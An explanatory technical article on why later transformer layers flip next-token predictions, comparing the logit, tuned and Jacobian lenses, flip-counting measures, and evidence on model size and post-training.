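# Why later layers of stronger language models flip predictions, and how to tell the explanations apart

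## Late flips and the explanations offered for them

A language model computes its next word layer by layer, and the leading word can be read off after each layer. A late flip occurs when the leading word at a fixed point near the end of the network differs from the word the model finally outputs. The hypothesis is that stronger models flip late more often than weaker ones. "Stronger" here means more accurate on tasks, and a model can be more accurate because it is larger, newer or further trained, which are three different comparisons. The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed and rests on measures that are not directly comparable. It helps to state the explanations exactly before counting flips, because two of them need an extra premise.

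### The residual stream and the two lenses

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it instead of replacing it.

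Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds is its layer write. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $F_k$ is the write of layer $k$, then the stream at the last layer $L$ is

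$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it. They saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by writing the negative of what they read from the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector's scale and multiplies it by the output matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The largest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and turns a vector of 1,600 components into 50,257 logits.

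The stream has the same length at every layer, so one can apply that last step early. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). On GPT-2, its predictions made sense through much of the network and gradually approached the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting to zero everything later layers would add to the stream. After the last layer nothing more is added, so the lens must reproduce the model's real output there. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports this check for every prompt it used.

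The tuned lens is the main alternative to the logit lens. Middle layers may store information in different coordinates from those the output matrix uses, and later layers may add nearly the same vector for every input, which the logit lens leaves out. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, and apply the logit lens to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. They choose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one, without changing the model. A method trained to predict the final answer may miss a temporary one, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the learned maps can obscure intermediate steps.

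### One prompt with two candidate answers

The correct completion of the prompt "The capital of Washington State is" is "Olympia", and "Seattle" is a tempting wrong answer. The pair comes from *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), whose opening illustration shows the probability of "Seattle" staying about level through the layers while the probability of "Olympia" rises in the higher ones. The numbers below are illustrative, for an imaginary 32-layer model under the logit lens. The margin is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Olympia".

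| After layer | Top token | "Seattle" | "Olympia" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "the" | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 16 | "Seattle" | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 24 | "Seattle" | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 28 | "Seattle" | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 32 | "Olympia" | 3.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 |

At layer 24, "Seattle" is about six times (e to the power 1.8) as probable as "Olympia". With layer 24 as the reference layer, this prompt is a late flip. Suppose also that "Seattle" ranks first at every layer from 16 to 28, and that an answer counts as settled once it has ranked first for eight layers in a row. Then the flip is also an overturn, because it replaces a settled answer. The commitment depth, which is the layer from which "Olympia" leads until the end, is one of the last four layers.

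The definition is limited to late flips because changes in the top prediction are routine in the first layers and can be explained without a theory of stronger models. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that early layers mostly rank very common tokens such as "the" first. In Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, the final layer replaced about 80 percent of those first-layer guesses.

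Individual examples of real late changes are easy to find. *Darkness Visible* (2026) traces a prompt on which "moon" overtakes "planet" at the eleventh layer's MLP in a 12-layer model. Chuang and colleagues compared intermediate and final distributions in the 32-layer LLaMA-7B for one question about the first Nigerian Nobel laureate. The differences stayed large into the highest layers for the name and the date, while words like "was" and "the" were stable from the middle layers on. A late change can also remove a correct answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find where this happens in a model that is counting characters.

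### When the rival overtakes

The step from "Seattle" to "Olympia" has an exact condition, and it is short. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the reference layer, with $d$ components. Many models end with RMS normalization, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a simpler form of the older LayerNorm. It divides the vector by its root mean square,

$$r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon},$$

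and multiplies each component by a learned gain $g$. The small constant $\epsilon$, which *LEMON* (2023) includes in its definition, keeps the divisor above zero. Write $w_A$ for the output vector of the leader A and $w_B$ for that of the rival B. The logit of A is $w_A \cdot (g \odot x)/r(x)$, where $\odot$ means multiplication component by component, and likewise for B. Subtract one from the other:

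$$\text{margin}(x) = \frac{x \cdot u}{r(x)}, \qquad u = g \odot (w_A - w_B).$$

The divisor is positive and is the same for both tokens, so it can stretch or shrink the margin but cannot change its sign. A leads B exactly when $x \cdot u$ is positive. By the end of the network the stream has become $x + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the sum of all later writes, and B leads when $(x + \Delta) \cdot u$ is negative. That is,

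$$\Delta \cdot u < -\,x \cdot u.$$

The last three rows of the table come from a stream of four components. Let $g = (1, 2, 1, 0.5)$, let the output vector of "Seattle" be $(2, 1, 0, 1)$ and that of "Olympia" $(1, 0, 1, 3)$. Then $u = (1, 2, -1, -1)$. After layer 24 the stream is $x = (4, 1, 1, 1)$, which gives $x \cdot u = 4$, a divisor of 2.18 and a margin of 1.8. Layers 25 to 28 together add $(-1, 0, 1, 0)$, which lowers $x \cdot u$ by 2, and "Seattle" still leads. Layers 29 to 32 add $(0, -1, 0, 1)$, which lowers it by another 3. Neither drop alone exceeds the initial 4, but their total of 5 does, so "Olympia" wins by 0.5.

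A single write of $(10, -5, 0, 0)$ in place of those writes would be more than five times as long as their sum, but its product with $u$ would be zero. The divisor would grow to 7.3, shrinking the margin from 1.8 to about 0.5, and "Seattle" would stay ahead. A large late write can therefore greatly reduce a model's apparent confidence without changing its answer.

The condition compares only two tokens, so to become the top prediction, B must satisfy the same kind of inequality against every other token in the vocabulary. Later layers also compute their writes from the stream, so $\Delta$ depends on $x$, and the inequality does not identify which earlier computation caused those writes. The condition is exact only for RMS normalization, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean and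 adds a learned shift after dividing. The shift contributes a fixed amount to the margin that the divisor does not affect, so with LayerNorm a change of scale alone can sometimes reverse the order of two close candidates.

Which explanation is right matters for reading intermediate states. A monitor that treated the top token at layer 24 as the model's answer would record "Seattle", and it would be wrong more often on stronger models if the hypothesis holds. It also matters for removing or skipping layers, because doing so removes part of $\Delta$. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) weakened the writes of the last 15 percent of layers in Qwen2.5-7B on prompts about who did what to whom. Answers changed on 29 percent of the items with the strongest mid-layer preference for the wrong token, compared with 3 percent of those with the weakest.

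### Three explanations, restated

It helps to separate lengths from directions. Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $u$, which says how squarely the stream points towards the leader. Let $b$ be the cosine of the angle between $\Delta$ and $-u$, which says how squarely the later writes point against the leader. When $b$ is positive, the flip condition becomes

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} > \frac{a}{b}.$$

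In the example, $a$ is 0.35 and $b$ is 0.94, so the combined length of the later writes must be at least 0.37 times that of the stream. Their actual combined length is 0.46 times that of the stream.

The confidence explanation concerns $a$ and how strongly the late layers write against the leader. For a given pair of tokens, the margin at the reference layer is proportional to $a$ (ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$), whatever the length of the stream. So a model that is more confident at layer 24 has a larger $a$ and, other things equal, flips *less*. For confidence to produce more flips, stronger models would have to write more strongly against a wrong leader in late layers, or have smaller margins at the reference layer and become confident only afterwards. Doubling every entry of $g$ doubles all the margins and raises the top probability, but it also doubles both sides of the flip condition,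 so sharpening alone doesn't change which predictions flip. The claim that stronger models are more confident can therefore explain late flips only if it specifies the layer and the tokens being compared.

One explanation is that a stronger model settles on a plausible answer earlier, which leaves more layers in which to replace it. Earlier settling changes which answer is in place to be overturned, and so determines $A$ in $w_A - w_B$ and therefore $u$. But a late flip counts whether or not the replaced token had settled, so earlier settling by itself turns some late flips into overturns of a settled answer without adding flips. Where the early answer is also the final one, it removes flips. The explanation therefore also requires that the early answers of stronger models are more often provisional. There is some evidence against this from protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026)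 found that their top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer and that later layers mostly adjust the probabilities around it. In many cases this pattern becomes clearer with scale. Those models choose among only about 20 amino acids, however, so they are weak evidence about text models.

The remaining explanation concerns $\lVert \Delta \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$, the size of the late writes relative to the stream. The stream is a running sum, and if it lengthens as writes accumulate, a late write of a given size has less effect. Training that makes every layer contribute to the output would raise the ratio. Because $b$ is never above 1, writes with a ratio below $a$ cannot flip the answer, whatever their direction. Larger writes make more flips possible, but their size does not determine their direction, so a large write can also favour the leader or, like the $(10, -5, 0, 0)$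 above, leave the order unchanged.

All three explanations can be true at once. The confidence and training explanations overlap, because longer writes also push the prediction harder, but they differ in where the extra length should appear. If training is responsible, late writes should be longer on ordinary prompts too, including those where no prediction flips.

### Two rivals

Any test also has to rule out two explanations that don't involve capability. One is post-training, the further training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an instruct model that follows instructions. The strong models in these comparisons have often had more post-training, or a different kind, and it can change the late layers directly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that base and instruct models commit to their final token at similar depths, in the last 15 percent of the network, but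 that margins in the instruct models rise steeply over the last two to four layers whether or not the answer is right. Deng compared base and instruct versions of the same models and found that post-training strengthened the mid-layer preference for wrong answers in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters and slightly weakened it in Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on the test pairs stayed at 97 percent or more. A difference in late layers between two models may therefore come from their post-training rather than their capability.

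The other rival explanation is that the logit lens decodes the middle layers incorrectly. Suppose the stream at layer 24 already holds "Olympia", but in coordinates that the output matrix does not decode properly, and the last layers only convert it. The logit lens would then show "Seattle" giving way to "Olympia" even though the model never preferred "Seattle" in any sense that affected its output. If the middle layers of stronger models use coordinates further from those of the output, these models will appear to flip more, and every quantity in the condition above will have the wrong value at the reference layer.

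## How to measure a flip, and how the readout can create or hide one

A flip rate depends on the readout as well as the model, so two researchers can get different rates from the same model and prompts. Before measuring a flip rate, a researcher has to choose the items and answer tokens, the readout, the reference layer and how to count flips.

### From prompts to a number

Every model being compared should get the same prompts. Each candidate answer should be a single token in every model's vocabulary, because a lens scores one token at a time. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and the two should count as one answer because otherwise a switch between them looks like a flip.

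The layer at which a model's final output token first reaches the top rank depends heavily on the kind of token. Gupta and colleagues measured this in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. Determiners such as "the" reached the top at about layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. For three-token facts in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Factual questions scored at the first answer token will therefore probably show more late flips than ordinary text, regardless of the model.

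A model may also favour one answer for reasons unrelated to the question, such as how common the word is. Deng controlled for this with pairs of prompts that share both candidate answers and differ only in a detail, such as a negation, that reverses the right answer. Subtracting the margin on one prompt from the margin on the other removes any shared preference. The difference doesn't show which token ranked first on either prompt, so counting flips also requires the top tokens.

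It is best to fix the readout and the reference layer before looking at any results. Models differ in depth, so the reference layer should be set as a fraction of the total depth. For example, 75 percent is layer 24 in a 32-layer model and layer 60 in an 80-layer model.

The last choice is what to count and what to divide the count by. Suppose two models each reach 10 percent of their correct answers by a late flip. The model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right will show nine such flips, and the model that gets 60 right will show six. Dividing by the number of correct answers removes this difference, which comes only from accuracy.

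### Four counts on the same prompt

Let $t_\ell$ be the top token after layer $\ell$, $L$ the last layer and $r$ the reference layer. Researchers use four counts, or close relatives of them:

- Disagreement with the final layer: $t_r \neq t_L$. With $r$ late in the network, this is the late flip.
- Changes between adjacent layers: the number of layers $\ell$ below $L$ for which $t_\ell \neq t_{\ell+1}$.
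- Overturns of settled answers: $t_r \neq t_L$, and $t_r$ has also ranked first in each of the last $m$ layers up to $r$.
- Commitment depth: the smallest $c$ for which $t_c, t_{c+1}, \dots, t_L$ are all the same token.

The table shows three imaginary ten-layer models completing "The capital of Washington State is". S stands for "Seattle", O for "Olympia" and T for "Tacoma".

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
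|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | the | the | S | S | S | S | S | S | O | O |
| Model Q | the | O | S | O | T | O | S | O | S | O |
| Model R | the | the | T | S | T | O | O | S | O | O |

Let layer 8 be the reference, and let three layers in a row count as settled. In model P, "Seattle" leads from layer 3 to layer 8 before "Olympia" takes over, so this is both a late flip and an overturn. The top token changes twice, after layers 2 and 8, and the commitment depth is 9. The same steps for the other two models give:

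| Count | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late flip at layer 8 | yes | no | yes |
| Adjacent changes | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Overturn | yes | no | no |
| Commitment depth | 9 | 10 | 9 |

If every prompt followed this pattern, Q would be the most changeable model by adjacent changes and by commitment depth, but the only one that never flips late. P and R would tie on late flips, though only P would overturn anything. Moving the reference layer changes the results just as much. Only Q flips when the reference is layer 9, while both P and Q flip when it is layer 7.

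A late flip at layer $r$ always means a commitment depth greater than $r$, but the reverse isn't always true, as Q shows. A paper that reports only late commitment therefore gives an upper limit on the late flip rate. Adjacent changes are the hardest count to compare across models, because an 80-layer model has 79 chances to change and a 32-layer model has 31, and tiny writes can swap two nearly tied tokens many times. The hypothesis about stronger models concerns disagreement at a late layer, and the earlier-settling explanation concerns overturns, so neither commitment depth nor adjacent changes can replace those measures.

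### What Gupta and colleagues counted

The largest set of published numbers close to a flip rate comes from Gupta and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). They ran GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on passages from English Wikipedia, cut each passage at a random word and decoded every layer with the tuned lens. Their "decision flip rate" is the percentage of top tokens at each layer that differ from the final layer's prediction.

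Later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80 percent of the early guesses. When the guess after the first layer was a token outside the thousand most frequent, the model replaced it almost every time. The replacement rate then fell with depth, so the 60 to 80 percent figure is not evidence of late flips.

Their multiple-choice study is more relevant here. They gave the models four worked examples and then a question with fixed options. The tasks were MMLU, a general-knowledge test with options A to D; a sentiment task with the options "positive" and "negative"; and two further tasks on inference and paraphrase. The valid options usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the later layers determined which one ranked highest. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading MMLU option kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on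 average all the way to the last layer.

That default can inflate a count of overturns. A model that starts every review at "positive" will seem to overturn a settled answer on each negative review, even though it may never have judged the review to be positive. Deng's subtraction between paired prompts would remove much of this effect.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the two phases without a lens. They used activation patching, copying the residual stream at the answer position of a sentiment prompt into an MMLU prompt at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer past a transition in the middle of the network. So the later stream carries the kind of answer that the model will give. But they scored only which task's options the model answered with, so the experiment doesn't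 test late flips, which are changes between options of the same task.

They also used the tuned lens to predict the transition layer, which they took to be the first layer where the valid options fill the top ranks. This worked for three models but failed for Llama3-8B, where words that were not options, such as "neutral", stayed near the top and made the predicted layer later.

These four models provide little evidence about whether capability raises the flip rate. Three of them are close in size, with between 6.9 and 8 billion parameters. GPT2-XL is smaller, but it is also the oldest and has 48 layers where the others have 32. The models come from several developers and differ in training text and vocabulary. If Llama3-8B flipped more than GPT2-XL, any of these differences could be the cause, and four models are too few to separate their effects. Gupta and colleagues did not set out to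 test capability. A fair test would need models that differ in as little else as possible, such as several sizes from one family trained on the same text.

### Flips that the logit lens creates

The logit lens works tolerably on GPT-2 but badly on several later models. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. A prompt ending in "is" would then decode as "is" through much of the network. If this continued past the reference layer, the lens would make nearly every prompt count as a late flip, and also as an overturn, because the input token stays on top for many layers.

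Failures that produce plausible words are harder to notice. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the model's average final probabilities. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, where zero would mean they were identical. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The logit lens favoured certain words almost regardless of the text, right up to the end of the network. When such a bias disappears in the last layers, another word replaces the favoured one, which adds to the count of flips.

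Part of the cause is a handful of components of the stream that have very large variance and are spread unevenly across layers. Even after removing these from Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues saw the stream's statistics drift steadily with depth and often change sharply at the final layer. The final change is a problem for measuring late flips, because the measurement compares predictions from before and after it.

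The choice of readout can change a finding's sign as well as its size. Belrose and colleagues measured commitment depth, which they call prediction depth, for Pythia-12B on multiple-choice tasks. They expected questions the model learned later in training to need more layers. With the tuned lens, the correlation between when a question was learned and its prediction depth was positive on all 11 tasks they report. With the logit lens, it was negative on two, including a task about duplicate questions, where it was −0.34 compared with 0.59 for the tuned lens. On that task, a researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that questions learned later were settled in earlier layers.

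### Flips that the tuned lens hides

The tuned lens errs in the opposite direction, because the map at each layer is trained to match the model's final output. Suppose that on many training prompts the stream at layer 24 favours "Seattle" and the last layers reliably change this to "Olympia". The map can then learn that such states lead to "Olympia", and the lens will show "Olympia" at layer 24. More regular corrections are easier to learn, so the lens could bias a comparison against the hypothesis if stronger models' corrections are more regular. The map is affine, so it can't learn every correction, but learning the common ones is enough to lower the count of flips.

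*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this kind of error. It compares three lenses on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. The tuned lens predicted the model's final output best at every depth, as its training would suggest, but it was the worst of the three at recovering the intermediate concept. On two of the six sets of prompts, it recovered almost nothing. The next token in those two sets was a full stop or a line break, so we would expect a lens that predicts the next token to show little else.

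A lens that reads an answer at an earlier layer does not necessarily show where that answer takes effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens as ways to find the layer of Gemma-2-2B where adding a vector to the residual stream best pushes the output towards a chosen answer. For analogies, the logit lens picked the best layer, 24, while the tuned lens picked layer 21, where adding the vector had only 8 percent of the effect it had at layer 24. Across five kinds of task, the logit lens matched or nearly matched the best layer in four, and the tuned lens did so in one.

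Still, the tuned lens does not remove every late change. When Belrose and colleagues gave three small models examples with wrong answers, accuracy measured with the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences whose true next-token probabilities were known. In Gemma 4 E4B, the tuned lens's readings at intermediate layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's output was. A lens that only reproduced the final answer at earlier layers could not have produced either result. A flip that appears under the tuned lens is therefore fairly good evidence that the model's prediction changed, while the absence of one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

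Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the learned matrix did almost nothing. The tuned lens got its advantage over the logit lens from the added vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. This may bear on the early guesses in Gupta's study. Gupta and colleagues had checked for a different bias by retraining the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" still came second among the top tokens in the early layers. But if an early state holds little information about the next word, the lens's best guess is a common word, whether or not the model proposed it. Much of the 60 to 80 percent would then measure how often a common word is the wrong answer. This remains a suspicion, because Sonnet 4.5 is very different from the four models that Gupta and colleagues used.

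The same comparison shows why the choice of lens matters especially for late flips. Between about 62 and 92 percent of the depth of Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens's readings moved towards those of the third lens that Gurnee and colleagues tested, while the tuned lens's readings stayed different from both. All three agreed in the final few layers. A reference layer near 75 or 80 percent depth is therefore in the range where the lenses disagree. Moving it into the last few layers would remove the disagreement but leave few flips to count.

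### A lens built from the later layers

That third lens is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives: it gives the change in every component of an output for a small change in each component of an input. Here the input is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and the output is the stream at the last layer, at that position or any later position $j$:

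$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,j}}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}\right], \qquad j \ge i.$$

The average runs over positions and about a thousand prompts. The lens then applies the logit lens to $J_\ell h_\ell$. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The lens is not trained to agree with the final answer, so training does not push it to skip ahead to that answer. But the true derivatives depend on the prompt and the position, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, so an average can be wrong for any particular prompt.

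*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B-it, an instruct model with 34 layers. Some prompts had the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. At the city's own token, the Jacobian lens placed the state among its top five words from layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22 (medians over 25 prompts). At the last token, where the model gives its answer, the gap was much smaller, with layer 23 for the Jacobian lens and layer 25 for the logit lens. In a search for answers to four kinds of question before the model had written any reasoning, the Jacobian lens was ahead by two layers at most. Its advantage was thus largest at the city's token, which a count of late flips leaves out.

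The readout can also create flips. At the last token of the Dallas prompt, the Jacobian lens ranks "Texas" first after layer 25, "Dallas" after layers 26 to 30 and "Austin" from layer 31. If layer 28 is the reference and an answer counts as settled after three layers, this prompt counts as an overturn. But the lens alone can't show whether "Dallas" was an answer the model was about to give. The lens ranks words that the state tends to promote at any later position, so "Dallas" may be information the model is still using. It may also be a real rival to "Austin", since Gemma's mistakes on these prompts were often to name the state or repeat the city.

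### Checking a flip

Barez and colleagues object that a token may be decodable from a state even if it plays no part in producing the output. They raise this about the tuned lens, but it applies to the other readouts too. Three checks help with this problem to different degrees.

The easiest check is to decode the same prompts with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. The two tend to err in opposite directions, so if both show a flip between the same two tokens, it is unlikely to come from either lens's error alone. A flip that only the logit lens shows may be an artefact of the coordinates, or a real change that the tuned lens has learned to predict from earlier layers. If neither lens shows a flip, one may still have occurred. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its residual stream, and found that neither lens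 could decode the answers from them. The tuned lens in that test could rescale the components of the stream but not mix them, so a full matrix might have done better. Even so, both lenses end in the same output matrix, so they can miss the same information.

Training a tuned lens on other text tests whether the lens has learned the correction itself. Deng first trained a lens on text like the test prompts, and the mid-layer preference for wrong answers shrank. The preference returned with a lens trained on general text. Deng concluded that the first lens had over-corrected by learning the phenomenon. This is the most likely explanation, but a lens also fits unfamiliar prompts less well, so poor fit could account for some of the restored preference. The check shows how much a result depends on the training text, but not which lens is right.

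Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it. On conversations, it did as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. This suggests that one lens can be used to compare a base model with its instruct version, so that a difference between lenses isn't mistaken for a difference between models.

The strongest check avoids the lens by transplanting the intermediate state into another prompt and running the remaining layers to see which answer the model gives. Deng did this with 278 items in 12 models, using a neutral prompt as the recipient, and found that mid-layer states pushed the models towards the wrong token. The wrong preference was therefore in the states, not just in the readout, although the same test showed that the logit lens had greatly exaggerated it in Llama.

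A transplant does not show what the model would have answered had it stopped at that layer. In the original prompt, later attention blocks can attend to the question and correct the answer. A neutral prompt contains no question, so a wrong token there shows only what the state supports without access to the question. The opposite error is also possible, because the later MLPs still run after the transplant. If they make the correction, a state that favoured the wrong answer can produce the right one. The layer and the recipient prompt both affect the result, so it makes sense to try several of each and to include states from unrelated prompts as a control.

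The token position where a lens is applied also matters. Zahedi and colleagues ran the Dallas prompt and replaced one state at a time with its counterpart from a prompt about Oakland. Up to layer 24, replacing the state at the city's token changed the answer, and replacing the state at the last token had no effect. From layer 25 on, the reverse was true. So before layer 25, the answer does not yet depend on what a lens reads at the last token. A reference layer for this kind of prompt in this model has to be at least layer 25 of 34.

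Even after that point, the model may not be using a readable word to work out the answer. At the last token, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the stream's "Texas" component with one for "California". Across the American prompts, such swaps produced the new state's capital in at most 8 percent of cases, against 92 percent when made at the city's token. On the Dallas prompt, the last-token swap made the model answer "California". The word at the last token could affect the model's output, but the model was no longer using it to work out the capital. Counting "Texas" there as an earlier answer would have wrongly recorded a flip, when the word was only left over from an intermediate step.

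## Whether stronger models flip more: size, generation and post-training

No published study appears to count late flips in models of different capability and then test whether confidence, earlier settling or training explains the difference. Two papers report related measurements. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) measure how often the top token changes when they overwrite part of a layer in six Llama and Qwen models. This "token flip rate" rises in the final layers and is lower in fine-tuned models, but it measures sensitivity to interference rather than changes from one layer to the next. *What do your logits know?* (2026) counts changes between layers, using the tuned lens on three models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. It pools the results from all three, so the counts can't show whether a more capable model changes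 its answer more often.

The evidence therefore comes from studies of related quantities, mainly Deng's work on mid-layer preferences and a study of stopping models early. These studies also compare different kinds of stronger model.

### Larger, newer or further trained

Larger models have more parameters and usually more layers. Different sizes within one family, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, share a vocabulary and much of their training recipe. Developers change almost everything at once between generations. For example, Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and gave Llama 3 a vocabulary four times as large. Further pretraining or post-training leaves a model's size, number of layers and vocabulary unchanged.

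Larger size, a newer generation or post-training doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, and different tests can rank the same models differently. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, ran several models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Qwen2-7B scored 24 percent on MMLU and Llama2-7B scored 41 percent, but on GSM8K Qwen2-7B scored 53 percent and Llama2-7B scored 21 percent. MMLU questions have four options, so Qwen2-7B did no better there than guessing. The prompt format, or the method of extracting answers from the output, is a more likely cause than a lack of knowledge.

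Even between a base model and its instruct version, it can be hard to tell which is stronger. In the main results of *The Alignment Paradox*, Mistral-7B's accuracy on factual questions falls from 52 to 42 percent after post-training, but in the paper's breakdown of the same two datasets, accuracy rises on both. A comparison of flip rates should therefore report accuracy on the same items it uses to count flips.

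### A wrong preference in the middle layers

Deng's main test uses 278 pairs of prompts: 200 that reverse a value, 48 with an explicit negation and 30 about permission. An invented example of a negation pair is "The lamp is on, so the room is" and "The lamp is not on, so the room is", with "bright" and "dark" as the candidate answers. Let $m_\ell$ be the logit of "bright" minus the logit of "dark" after layer $\ell$. The quantity of interest is

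$$D_\ell = m_\ell(\text{on}) - m_\ell(\text{not on}).$$

When $D_\ell$ is positive, the readout separates the two prompts in the right direction. Deng's "wrong-dip" is the greatest distance $D_\ell$ reaches from zero on the side opposite its final value, measured between 25 and 90 percent of the model's depth.

Suppose the margins for the two prompts are 1.0 and 1.5 in the middle of the network, and 3.0 and −2.0 at the end. Then $D_\ell$ goes from −0.5 to 5, so the dip is 0.5. If the middle margins were 1.5 and 1.0 instead, there would be no dip. But in both cases, the leading answer on the second prompt flips from "bright" in the middle layers to "dark" at the end.

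Conversely, if the model ends up right on both prompts, a dip at some layer means that the leading candidate changes after that layer on at least one of them. But a dip at 40 percent of the depth may end long before a late reference layer, so the wrong-dip is direct evidence that models overturn mid-layer preferences and only indirect evidence about late flips.

Deng reports 17 models, although the base and instruct pairs in the paper add up to 18. Comparisons between families use a causal version of the dip, measured with the transplants described earlier. The two measures differ greatly for Llama, where the logit lens gave a dip of 0.72 and the transplants gave 0.023.

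### What post-training adds at each size

For each pair of models, Deng subtracted the base model's causal dip from the instruct model's. The $t$ value is the average difference over the 278 prompt pairs, divided by its standard error. In a single test, a value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

| Model | Change in dip after post-training | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
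| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |

The Qwen2.5 rows show how much post-training adds to the dip at each size. They don't show that larger models flip more, because the total also depends on the base model. If the base models' dips were 0.40 at 0.5B and 0.10 at 32B, for example, the instruct models' dips would be about 0.41 and 0.28, and the larger model would have the smaller dip. The effect of post-training also doesn't grow gradually with size, since nearly three quarters of the increase comes between 1.5B and 3B.

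The $t$ values are calculated across prompts, and each row has only one base model and one instruct model. They therefore show that the two models in each row differ on prompts of this kind, but a second training run at the same size might give a different result.

Deng calls the Llama-3-8B result a significant reversal, which seems too strong. Even if post-training had no effect on any of the nine models, the chance of at least one $t$ value that far from zero would be nearly one in five. Llama's causal dip was also close to zero to begin with. The safer conclusion is that post-training strengthened the wrong mid-layer preference in Qwen2.5 from 3B upwards but not in Llama-3-8B.

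A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper shows more directly that equally accurate models can have different dips. Deng trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model in two ways on the same data. Training on the final answer alone brought accuracy on new items to 100 percent and raised the causal dip from 0.129 to 0.360. Adding a penalty for wrong margins in the middle layers also brought accuracy to 100 percent, but lowered the dip to 0.043.

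At 7B, ordinary training raised the dip from 0.230 to 0.378, while training with the penalty lowered it to 0.068, again with accuracy at or near 100 percent. In Llama-3-8B, ordinary training slightly lowered the dip. How often a model overturns a wrong preference can therefore depend on how developers trained it, even when accuracy is the same. These were small fine-tuning runs on narrow data, so they show that training can change the dip but not how commercial post-training usually affects it.

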